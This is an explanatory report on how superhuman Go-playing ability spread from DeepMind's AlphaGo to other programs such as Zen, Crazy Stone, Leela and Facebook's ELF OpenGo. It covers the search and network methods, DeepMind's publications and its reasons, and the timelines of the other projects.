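# How fast superhuman Go play spread from DeepMind to other programs

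## Go programs, AlphaGo and what counts as superhuman

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built it. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. DeepMind published papers about AlphaGo and its successors but never released the programs. Over the following years, companies and groups of volunteers built Go programs that beat top professionals, and some of them put their work online for anyone to download. This spread of a capability from the group that first had it to other developers and then to ordinary users is called diffusion. Diffusion is convenient to study in Go because the programs played each other in public matches and tournaments, and the dates and scores are still available.

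In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents draws. Komi is the only compensation in an even game, but when one player is clearly stronger, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, a beginner, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan (9 dan on some online servers), and each step is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, written 1p to 9p, and its whole range is worth only two or three handicap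 stones.

### Why older search methods failed

Classical chess programs look ahead by trying each legal move, each reply to it and so on to some depth. They score the positions they reach with a formula (the evaluation function) and choose the move whose worst outcome is best. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997. Go has far more sequences of moves to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, against about 250 and 150 for Go. The number of possible sequences is therefore roughly 35 to the power of 80 for chess, which has 124 digits, and 250 to the power of 150 for Go, which has 360.

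No machine can search the full game tree of chess or Go, so programs rely heavily on an evaluation function to score positions, and Go was even harder to evaluate than to search. A chess program can score a position tolerably well by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent can capture them, which may not be settled until a fight fifty moves later. Programmers never found a formula that judged this well enough.

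In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which needs no such formula. To judge a position, an MCTS program plays the game to its end many times with quick, partly random moves and averages the results. It steers more and more of these trials toward the moves that have done well so far. Go programs improved greatly at first. The computer scientist Plaat (2020) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that they then stagnated around strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away.

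Results from the Densei-sen, a yearly event in Japan, give an idea of how far other programs still were behind professionals. The two best programs of a computer tournament each played one game there against a 9p professional. According to *Densei matches*, the programs Zen, Crazy Stone and DolBaram won three of the five games in which they received four stones between 2013 and 2015, and Crazy Stone lost the only game with three. On 23 March 2016, eight days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, Zen won with three stones and another program, DarkForest, lost with three. Eight games are few, and the time limits were short, but Zen and Crazy Stone had also reached only an amateur rank, 6 dan, on the online Go server KGS, which suggests a similar gap.

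### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called network weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the output fits a set of examples. AlphaGo has two main networks, one to reduce the number of moves searched and one to evaluate positions more accurately.

The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs in about 30 million positions from KGS. On positions outside the training set, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then improved a copy through self-play. The copy played earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, this copy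 won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, which simulated 100,000 games for every move.

The value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. It was again trained on about 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Training on whole games had not worked because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, which led the network to memorise outcomes instead of learning to evaluate positions.

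MCTS ties the two together. One pass of the search is a playout, and it has four steps.

1. **Selection.** From the current position the program follows, turn by turn, the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier playouts through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The bonus u favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried: u = c × P × √M / (1 + N). P is the policy network's probability for the move, N the number of visits to it, M the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant, 5 in the match against Fan Hui.
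2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the stored tree the program adds a new position, and the policy network supplies P for each move from there.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network scores the position. A fast, crude policy also plays the game out to the end, and the program takes the mean of the two verdicts.
4. **Backup.** The program carries the score back along the path and updates Q and N for every move on it.

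When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. To see what the bonus does, suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has P = 0.4, 80 visits and Q = 0.10, while move B has P = 0.1, 4 visits and Q = 0.05. The bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10 / 81, about 0.25, for A and 5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 1 for B. The next playout therefore tries B, although A has the better average. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its average also drops, the search goes back to A.

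(DeepMind's word for the crude game in step 3 is "rollout". Some Go programmers use that word for the whole pass, which causes confusion when they compare settings.)

The version of AlphaGo that combined the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. The policy network trained to imitate humans worked better inside the search than the stronger copy trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave them four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. These programs had been receiving about the same handicap from 9p professionals. White kept its komi in AlphaGo's handicap games, so the handicap was somewhat smaller than the usual four stones.

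### What AlphaGo Zero changed

In October 2017 DeepMind presented a successor that learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two networks into one that output move probabilities p and a forecast v of the winner. They also dropped the rollouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board, so the network saw only the stones, their recent history and whose turn it was.

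Training starts from random weights, hence from random play. The program plays itself and runs 1,600 playouts for each move. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, and these usually pick out much stronger moves than p, because they come from looking ahead. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

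l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third penalises large weights. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, which give better targets for further training. A new version took over generating games only if it beat the current version in more than 55% of 400 test games. The loop needs no human examples because the rules of Go determine who won.

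After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest version until then, by 89 to 11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day of training. Programs that start from random play and learn without human games are called "zero-style" programs.

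### Elo ratings

Comparisons between Go programs mostly use the Elo scale, on which only differences count. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

With a lead of 230 points, roughly one amateur dan on KGS, the exponent is −0.575 and A should win 79% of games. (Both DeepMind papers print the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten, but their worked percentages fit only the power of ten.) DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. With that 327-point lead, Zero should win 87% of games against Master, and it won 89 of 100.

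Ratings are less informative about the gap between programs and humans. Silver and colleagues warn in the AlphaGo Zero paper that games among versions of one program push ratings unrealistically high, and they included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play. Those matches are weak evidence for ratings some 1,400 points above the version Lee played. Silver and colleagues report no game between AlphaGo Zero and a human, so the claim that it is superhuman rests on its wins over versions that had beaten professionals.

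The numbers are more useful within the AlphaGo family, where they help show where the strength came from. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new training algorithm above all. The experiments in the paper show that network design also contributed a lot. With the same training games, a residual network (a layout borrowed from image recognition) added over 600 points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. The absence of human games probably mattered less for strength. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made features, and it was only those 327 points behind. Still, not needing a collection of expert games removed one obstacle for developers who wanted to repeat the work.

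### DeepMind's milestones and the superhuman threshold

- **October 2015:** AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, 2p and European champion, 5–0. DeepMind announces the result in January 2016.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 9p, 4–1 in Seoul.
- **December 2016 to January 2017:** AlphaGo Master, on an anonymous account called first "Magister" and then "Master", wins 60 of 60 online games against top professionals.
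- **May 2017:** AlphaGo Master beats Ke Jie, then number one in the world, 3–0. DeepMind retires AlphaGo from competition.
- **October 2017:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero.
- **December 2017:** DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which applies the same approach to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

A Go program is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human professionals in even games under stated conditions. It can still have weaknesses, and Lee Sedol found one in AlphaGo when he won the fourth game of their match. AlphaGo's earlier match with Fan Hui does not meet the definition, because Fan was far from the top of the professional ranks and won two of the five informal games, which were played at faster time limits than the formal ones. On the day the 2016 paper appeared, Aja Huang of DeepMind wrote in an online discussion that the match in Seoul would show whether DeepMind had "a Go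 program that is stronger than any human".

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo the first program to achieve superhuman performance in Go, and the natural date for this is March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. But five games prove little about reliability, since each of two equal players has a 19% chance of winning at least four. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins remove that doubt. Nearly all of those games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, but Master also beat Ke Jie in a match with longer time limits. Any estimate of how far other developers lagged behind DeepMind therefore needs to state its starting point, because counting from Master's winning streak instead of the Lee Sedol match shortens the lag by about ten months.

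### Three things that "spread" can mean

The other end of the measurement needs a name as well, because superhuman Go can "spread" in at least three senses.

Another developer may have a superhuman program. This requires knowing the method, having enough computing power for training, and demonstrating the program's strength in a match or tournament. The developer can keep the program on its own servers, so outsiders see only the results.

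A separate event is when anyone can download a superhuman program. This requires someone to publish the network weights, which makes the program "open-weight" and lets users start playing at once. A user with only the source code must first repeat the training, and even AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took millions of games, with 1,600 playouts for every move.

Finally, whether a program is superhuman on a home computer depends on how many playouts the computer can complete in the time allowed for a move. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs). On a single machine its rating was 2,890 with eight GPUs and 2,181 with one, so it would have been much weaker on most home computers. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's own TPU chips. Its network reached 3,055 without any search, by playing the move it considered most probable.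 That is within 100 points of the distributed AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and it matters more to home users because it takes only one network evaluation per move.

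## What DeepMind published and what it kept

Between January 2016 and December 2018, DeepMind published three papers (one in two versions), a few batches of game records and a teaching website. It did not release the source code, the network weights or the millions of self-play games it had used for training, so anyone who wanted to build a program like AlphaGo had to work from the published material.

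### The 2016 paper and the 2017 game records

DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper, published in *Nature* in January 2016, describes the version that beat Fan Hui. A competent team could rebuild that version's policy network fairly quickly, because the KGS games used to train it were free to download and the idea of training a network to predict expert moves was already public. A University of Alberta timeline lists two earlier papers on this idea, one from DeepMind in December 2014 and one from Edinburgh in February 2015.

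The value network was harder to reproduce because it needed about 30 million self-play games. Hiroshi Yamashita, developer of the Go program Aya, wrote in the Go programmers' mailing-list thread *it's alphago* (2017) that so many games would need many computers, but that the community might be able to share the work. He also expected that once someone published enough strong self-play games, "everyone can make pro level program". The developer of Many Faces of Go had written in the same thread that a lone developer could not compete with AlphaGo, though one person or a small team could reach professional level.

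Training also took a lot of computation. *AlphaGo Replication*, an open-source attempt to rebuild the system, quotes the paper's figures for one stage, which took 340 million training steps and about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The project's status note reads "not yet a full implementation".

DeepMind's 2016 paper described the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, so even a perfect copy would have been weaker than the version that beat Lee Sedol two months later. DeepMind explained the differences only in October 2017, in the methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper. The Lee version had larger networks, trained for longer. Its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search, and DeepMind repeated that step several times. The Fan version's value network had learned only from games between policy networks. DeepMind gave the Lee version an Elo rating of 3,739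 and the Fan version 3,144, which implies that the Fan version would lose about 97% of games between them.

The next release followed the match against Ke Jie in May 2017. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017), a blog post by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and David Silver, who led the research, announced 50 games of AlphaGo against itself at full tournament time limits. DeepMind released ten a day. Top players had repeatedly asked for AlphaGo's private games, according to the news report *After Win in China, AlphaGo’s Designers Explore New AI*, and professionals found plenty to study in the 50 released. But the games were nearly useless for training a network, because fifty games of 200 moves contain about 10,000 positions, and the value network had needed 30 million from separate games.

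### From AlphaGo Zero to the pseudocode

The AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017 gives much more detail, and a programmer can write the network almost line by line from it. The input is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the current player's stones at the last eight turns, eight show the opponent's, and one shows the colour to play. Then come 20 or 40 blocks of layers with 256 filters each, and two output branches, one for moves and one for the winner. Silver and colleagues also give most settings of the training loop. Each training step uses 2,048 positions, drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. To keep the games varied, the program mixes 25% random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. To save time, it resigns games it appears to be losing, at a threshold chosen so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were still winnable.

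DeepMind let readers download a selection of AlphaGo Zero's games, but not the 4.9 million games from the three-day run or the 29 million from the 40-day run. The paper's data statement covers only two public collections of human games, which served for comparison. Silver and colleagues say they tuned a few search settings automatically to make the program play as well as possible, but they do not give the values.

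The paper also doesn't give the number of machines that played the training games. It lists 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary servers for adjusting the weights, but Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) guessed in *ELF OpenGo*, the paper on Facebook's open-source rebuild of AlphaZero, that self-play took far more computing power. Other published figures allow a rough estimate. A search of 1,600 playouts took 0.4 seconds. If games averaged 250 moves, 4.9 million of them would take 490 million seconds, or 15.5 years, on one machine. Tian gives the same figure for a single GPU in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides. Finishing in three days would have taken about 1,900 such machines working in parallel, or about 1,100 if games averaged 150 moves. An outside team could see from this that it needed either a very large cluster or much more time.

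DeepMind disclosed more about its hardware in December 2017. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), reports 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 newer ones for training. In Go, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours of training, and later won 60 of 100 games against an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

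The preprint also simplified the method. AlphaZero updates one network continually and skips the test games that decided whether a new version of AlphaGo Zero took over self-play. It also uses only 800 playouts per move in self-play. Tian and colleagues, who had less hardware than DeepMind, found that the first change let their machines generate self-play games more than five times as fast. When they trained small networks for 12 hours by each method, the network trained by AlphaZero's method beat the other 100 games to 0. However, the preprint refers readers to the AlphaGo Zero paper for everything it does not specify, so it did not supply the search settings missing from that paper.

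Also in December 2017, DeepMind launched the teaching tool it had promised in May, a website showing AlphaGo's estimated winning chances for a fixed collection of openings. Players could look up these openings, but they could not have AlphaGo analyse their own games, and developers could not use the tool to train or run a program. One player had predicted these limits in the forum thread *Maybe the upcoming AlphaGo Teaching Tool is not what it seem* but was not worried, expecting other teams to catch up eventually, as they had in chess after Deep Blue.

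*Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the AlphaZero paper in December 2018. It came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's logic that does not run as it stands but includes values for some of the missing settings. Some other numbers had changed since the preprint. VentureBeat (2018) reported 13 days of training for Go, compared with 34 hours in the preprint. Developers had a much easier job starting in 2019 than in 2017, but Facebook (2018) had released a working program, with code and weights, seven months before the pseudocode appeared.

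### What Facebook's team had to work out

Facebook's rebuild is the best record of what the papers left open, because the team listed the gaps and explained most of its choices.

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Facebook's choice | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | not given | not given | 1.5 | best of three values in shortened training runs |
| Virtual loss | not given | not given | 1 | games against six other values |
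| Replay buffer | 500,000 games | not given | 500,000 games | copied from AlphaGo Zero |
| Temperature of training targets | unclear | unclear | 1 for all moves | no comparison reported |
| Self-play hardware | not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs | smaller cluster, slower chips |

The exploration constant is the c in the formula for the search bonus u. If c is too low, the program overlooks good moves, and if it is too high, the program spreads its playouts over too many moves to look far ahead. The value of 5 from 2016 was not a reliable guide, because that search still used rollouts.

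Virtual loss keeps processor threads that search the same tree at once from all following the same promising path. The program records a temporary loss for a move while one thread is examining it, which sends the other threads elsewhere. Tian and colleagues tested versions with different virtual loss values against a version set to 1. The version set to 0.5 won 49% of its games, but the version set to 2 won only 32% and the one set to 0.1 only 22%. Wrongly guessing 2 would have weakened the program by about 130 Elo points, and guessing 0.1 by about 220.

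The replay buffer stores the recent games from which training draws its positions. If it is too small, the network learns the peculiarities of a few games. Tian calls a large buffer "the key" to avoiding this. DeepMind had published the size for AlphaGo Zero, so Facebook's team could copy it and hope that AlphaZero's was similar.

The temperature τ controls how the search turns visit counts into move probabilities. The search raises each count to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three moves have 80, 15 and 5 visits. With τ = 1 their probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, while with τ near zero the first move gets 100%. AlphaGo Zero chose its self-play moves with τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a game and with τ near zero after that. The paper leaves unclear whether the network's training targets also switch. If they do, the network no longer learns from move 31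 on which moves besides the most visited one were worth considering.

Facebook's team also had problems that had less to do with missing numbers. Early in training, its network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and White's wins made up too much of the training data until the team sampled both sides' wins equally. DeepMind's networks also use batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales signals inside the network using running averages. In the usual software, those averages lagged behind the changing weights and made the program weaker, so the team had to recompute them after every 1,000 training steps. Training was also sensitive to the ratio of self-play games to training steps. DeepMind's published totals work out to about seven games per step for AlphaGo Zero and 30 for AlphaZero. Facebook's team found that going well below ten hindered its own training,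 so it could not have copied AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

Tian and colleagues write that the cost, together with the lack of code and models, made the approach "very difficult, if not impossible" to reproduce. Their timetable suggests that a rich company could do it, though with difficulty. According to Tian's slides, the project started in January 2018, and its program was beating professionals by April. The team had to run experiments to make up for the missing settings, but this does not seem to have delayed them for long. For most university groups, the need for 2,000 GPUs was the more serious obstacle.

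DeepMind's method was enough to reach superhuman play, but later work showed that much of the computation it used was avoidable. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on David Wu's open-source program KataGo, estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as Facebook's program.

### DeepMind's reasons

In Google's May 2017 post retiring AlphaGo, Hassabis and Silver called the Ke Jie match "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". They said the team would move on to general algorithms that might help scientists find new cures, save energy or invent materials. They also said they would publish one more paper, and hoped other developers would "pick up the baton", as developers had after the first, and build strong Go programs of their own.

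Hassabis told The Verge that week that DeepMind did not plan to release AlphaGo widely because of "complications", but that he was more than happy for others to use the research. He expected other companies to learn from the next paper. Some had evidently learned from the first, since by his estimate Fine Art, from the Chinese company Tencent, and DeepZenGo, the Japanese successor to Zen, had already reached about 9 dan with similar methods.

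DeepMind had much the same motives for its later publications. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say their main contribution was proving that a program can become superhuman without human knowledge of the game. Hassabis told VentureBeat that DeepMind used games because they were a convenient testing ground for algorithms meant for real-world problems. One would expect such reasons from a research laboratory that wants credit for a general method, and they explain why DeepMind published the papers better than they explain why it did not release the code.

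We can only guess what the "complications" were. AlphaGo ran on Google's own chips and presumably used a lot of internal software, so a public version would have been laborious to prepare and support. DeepMind may also have wanted to keep code that was useful for other projects. Neither the retirement post nor the AlphaGo Zero paper mentions either of these reasons or a fear of misuse.

A post in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017) quotes *Nature*'s record for the AlphaGo Zero paper, which the journal received on 7 April 2017, accepted in September and published on 19 October. DeepMind had therefore decided to publish before the Ke Jie match, so neither the match nor AlphaGo's retirement can have prompted the decision. When Hassabis said that others would learn from the next paper, the journal had probably had the manuscript for seven weeks. The Verge expected a paper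 about AlphaGo Master, but the one that appeared is about its close relative AlphaGo Zero. The journal's review also gave DeepMind another half year with a method nobody else had seen, though nothing suggests that DeepMind intended this.

AlphaGo's retirement made it harder to measure how far behind other programs were. A player in the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* noted that AlphaGo no longer played other programs, so it would not be clear whether or when one of them surpassed it.

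### Which disclosure mattered most

Other developers learned from DeepMind that a program could beat top professionals, how the 2016 version of AlphaGo worked, and how to beat them with a simpler method that didn't use human games. The start dates of later projects suggest roughly which of these their developers were waiting for.

Not every strong program needed the simpler recipe in the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017. Fine Art began in 2016, and Hassabis put it and DeepZenGo at about 9 dan five months before the paper came out. This was his estimate, not a match result, and 9 dan is not necessarily superhuman. It is still good evidence that companies with staff and hardware could reach professional level using what was public in 2016.

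Open projects started later, with Facebook's team beginning three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Tian and colleagues also list Leela Zero, a volunteer project from 2017, and MiniGo and PhoenixGo, both from 2018, among the attempts to reproduce AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so these too began after the papers they tried to reproduce. Volunteers had also been interested in the 2016 recipe. In the forum thread *Paper discussion*, begun by 28 January 2016, a reader thought that a small version "could be doable". But the 2016 system had many more parts than AlphaGo Zero, and according to the status note of *AlphaGo Replication*, that project was still working on the first training stages. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games are also independent of one another, so thousands of strangers can each contribute a few, much as Yamashita had suggested ten months earlier.

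The simpler 2017 recipe therefore seems to have been decisive for the open programs but unnecessary for the first strong company programs. Start dates do not show whether the companies were responding to the 2016 recipe or just to the proof that a computer could beat a professional. DeepMind published the method when it announced the win over Fan Hui, and the match with Lee Sedol followed within two months, so developers who began later in 2016 already knew the method and both results. The effect of the 2017 recipe is similarly hard to separate from the news that came with it, that a self-taught program had beaten the Lee version 100–0. Developers who started at the end of 2017 also had newer graphics chips, more mature free software and almost two years of other people's experience with neural networks in Go. Projects that failed early may have left no start date to count.

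The dates also don't show how long the others would have needed without DeepMind's second recipe, though it may not have been very long. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues credit Thomas Anthony and two co-authors with a similar method, in which a network learns from its own search, and with using it to beat the previous best results in the board game Hex. Anthony's paper was for a conference in early December 2017. Such conferences take submissions months in advance, so his team had probably found the central idea before they could read about AlphaGo Zero.

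## How Zen, Crazy Stone and other older programs adopted deep learning

When DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper appeared in January 2016, Zen, Crazy Stone, Leela and DolBaram had been competing for years, and some were on sale. Their developers already had a working tree search and could begin by replacing one part of it, whereas a newcomer had to write a whole program. This head start helped a great deal at first. Zen rose from 6 to 9 dan on KGS by September 2016. But in March 2017 it lost to Fine Art, which Tencent had not yet begun when the AlphaGo paper came out.

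### What the networks replaced

An MCTS program needs a fast way to choose moves in two places. In the tree, it has to choose which moves to try first. In the simulated games, the moves have to be at least plausible, because the average result of nonsense games is a poor guide. Crazy Stone used patterns, which are small arrangements of stones around a point, for both. *Crazy Stone*, a 2007 entry in a tournament database, attributes the program's progress to patterns that improved the random simulations and pruned bad moves. With a large database of patterns from expert games, Crazy Stone could predict the expert's move about 35% of the time. DeepMind's policy network reached 57%, though on different positions.

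The policy network was the easy part to add because it replaces the patterns in the existing search. A value network can supplement the random simulations or replace them.

Either network slows the program down. Coulom once said that the older Crazy Stone ran about 2,000 playouts a second on each core of a PC. His version of early 2018 evaluated 3,200 positions with its network for each move, and the older program could have run that many playouts on four cores in less than half a second. The networks had to be accurate enough to make up for the playouts the program no longer had time to run.

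### Zen and the DeepZenGo project

Yoji Ojima started writing Zen around 2005, and Hideki Kato joined in 2009 to make it run on several computers at once. According to a Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence poster for a public match (JSAI, 2015), Zen won 25 of the 28 tournaments it entered in 2011 and 16 of 20 in 2012. It ran on four PCs with a total of 30 processor cores. The publisher Mynavi sold home editions as *Tencho no Igo* ("Zenith Go").

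On 1 March 2016, about a week before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the Japanese internet company Dwango held a press conference to launch the DeepZenGo project. According to a translated summary that the forum member pookpooi passed on in *Deep Zen Go*, Zen's developer had approached Dwango because Zen was a personal project without the resources for deep learning or the servers it needed. Dwango assigned its deep learning expert to the team. The developer of Ponanza, a shogi program that had beaten professionals, also joined, as did a research group at the University of Tokyo. The university's Matsuo Lab later wrote that it was helping to develop the program. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional Go association, promised support.

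The team wanted to beat AlphaGo within six to twelve months. It estimated that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points ahead and expected to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes. The gap was probably larger. AlphaGo's four-stone handicap games against Zen suggest around 1,000 points, although DeepMind had tested an older Zen. The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol the following week was also stronger than the one in the paper.

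Even so, Zen improved fast. It was already 7 dan on KGS at the launch, using 24 cores. By July it was 8 dan, presumably with a policy network, the forum member yoyoma wrote in *Zen19K 8d*. The team then told KGS players that it had added a value network, and Zen reached 9 dan, the highest rank on KGS. Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) dates this to September. Dwango's server had two Xeon processors and four Titan X graphics cards, while AlphaGo had used 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. Fast online games are a lenient test, though, and Zen sometimes badly misplayed complicated fights it should have won.

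Much of what outsiders know about Zen's later problems comes from Kato's posts in the mailing-list thread *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, begun by Morawiecki (2017). Zen's value network had learned from games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, but the World Go Championship in March 2017 used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. Zen played White in its first game there, so its network evaluated positions as if Zen had one more point than it did. At one stage in the endgame, Zen estimated its winning chances at 84% when it was already two or three points behind. Kato wrote that the team had known about the mismatch but expected it to matter so rarely that they put off fixing it, which was "not so easy". Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela, explained in the same thread that training a network took only two to four weeks of running someone else's software, and that the hard part was getting game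 data for another komi.

The next day the team set komi to 5.5 as a stopgap. Kato thought this worked, but Zen lost a winning position because its value network mistook some of Zen's doomed stones for a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones first. When Kato later gave Zen the same position with two minutes a move, it always chose a sensible move. He suspected that the much longer search in the match had given Zen time to find a path to the supposed seki and steer toward it.

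Zen's home editions came out separately. According to a forum post in *Crazystone* (2016), Zen 6 was due on 3 June 2016 for about 11,000 yen and won 95% of games against its predecessor. In March 2017 Kato expected the latest version to be about one stone weaker on a gaming PC than on the match server, and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. He left the release date to Mynavi. Zen 7 was on sale by October 2017, as buyers noted in *Tenchou no Igo 7 Zen* (2017), and the publisher advertised its playing level as 9 dan. This was about 13 months after Zen reached that rank on KGS, and the same month that DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

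DeepZenGo ended with three games against top professionals between 24 March and 7 April 2018. Dwango's published match rules, *囲碁電王戦 FINAL 対局ルール*, called the series "final" but gave no reason, and macelee, in *DeepZenGo to retire?*, did not know whether a stronger program would follow. The project may have ended because it had lost its purpose, which was to beat AlphaGo. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo ten months earlier, and by 2018 Fine Art had replaced Zen as the strongest program still competing.

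### Crazy Stone

Rémi Coulom, the inventor of MCTS, developed Crazy Stone, and the company Unbalance sells it. Progress had slowed just before AlphaGo. In October 2015, Coulom told players in the forum thread *Crazystone*, begun by Pippen (2015), that the program had become stronger since 2013, but not by enough to justify a new English edition. Unbalance released a new English edition with deep learning on 16 May 2016.

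According to the publisher's sales page, Steam's *Crazy Stone Deep Learning* (2016), this edition replaced the pattern database with a neural network and won more than 90% of games against the 2013 edition. A 90% win rate corresponds to about 380 Elo points, or more than one and a half KGS ranks, and the 95% reported for Zen 6 corresponds to about 510 points. Both win rates come from matches between versions of the same program, which tend to exaggerate progress. Coulom's result on KGS is better evidence because the opponents were people. Crazy Stone reached 7 dan there on an ordinary four-core machine at two seconds a move. Coulom had connected it only to calibrate its weaker levels and, as he wrote later in *Crazystone*, had not expected it to get that far.

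The levels up to 1 kyu did no search. Coulom had collected games of weak KGS players and trained networks to imitate them, which made the program lose in a more human way. From 1 dan upward it used "MCTS as usual", with a network to make it stronger. Buyers soon noticed that the top level could play excellent moves and then overlook a simple capture. One buyer, who put himself at about 3 dan, beat it in two even games and suspected that the search was too narrow. A policy network could plausibly cause this, because a search with few playouts may never try the crucial move if the network gives it a very low probability.

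By February 2018 Coulom had removed the random simulations from Crazy Stone. In the mailing-list thread *Crazy Stone is back* (2018), he described a 20-layer network and said the next would have 40 layers, "like Master". Unbalance later sold the engine as *Saikyou no Igo Zero* ("Strongest Go Zero"). A 2020 Nihon Ki-in catalogue listed it at 11,000 yen and described Crazy Stone as reborn "from Zero" at 9 dan. The name suggests zero-style training, but an advertisement is weak evidence of how Coulom trained the engine.

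### Leela, DolBaram and smaller programs

Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, had entered Leela in competitions since at least 2008, when it came third at the Computer Olympiad. In February 2017 he released a free version that used deep learning, and Korean news reports called it close to professional level. It was the first free program of that strength that people could run on their own computers. Pascutto published the last version, 0.11.0, on 24 October 2017, five days after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, and then focused on a new program, Leela Zero.

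The Korean program DolBaram had been close behind the leaders. Wikipedia's *Computer Go UEC Cup* records that it came second to Crazy Stone at a major Japanese tournament in March 2015, and in early 2016 other developers still ranked it with Zen and Crazy Stone. In December 2017 it lost its first knockout game at another Japanese tournament. These results show that DolBaram fell behind, but not when or how its developers added neural networks.

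Smaller programs also adopted neural networks. By autumn 2016 Many Faces of Go was using an 18-layer network without a graphics card, according to the hardware list of the *Autumn 2016 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016). Another programmer, Matsuzaki, added a network to the open-source program Ray. Detlef Schmicker trained a value network for the program Oakfoam on human games from KGS, with separate inputs for different values of komi. Such inputs could have prevented Zen's problem in March 2017, but Schmicker had not really tested whether they helped.

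### Why the head start did not last

The developers themselves pointed to the cost of computing. Zen's developer gave it as his reason for going to Dwango. Coulom, in a video that pookpooi summarised in early March 2016, estimated AlphaGo's hardware at a million dollars and did not expect to catch up. He added that the whole project had probably cost far more, because the paper described only the methods that worked and DeepMind had also paid for those that failed. Both men said this before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so these were predictions rather than explanations of what later went wrong. A 2019 column in IPSJ Magazine, a Japanese computing journal, gave the enormous need for computing power as the reason companies were doing most Go development.

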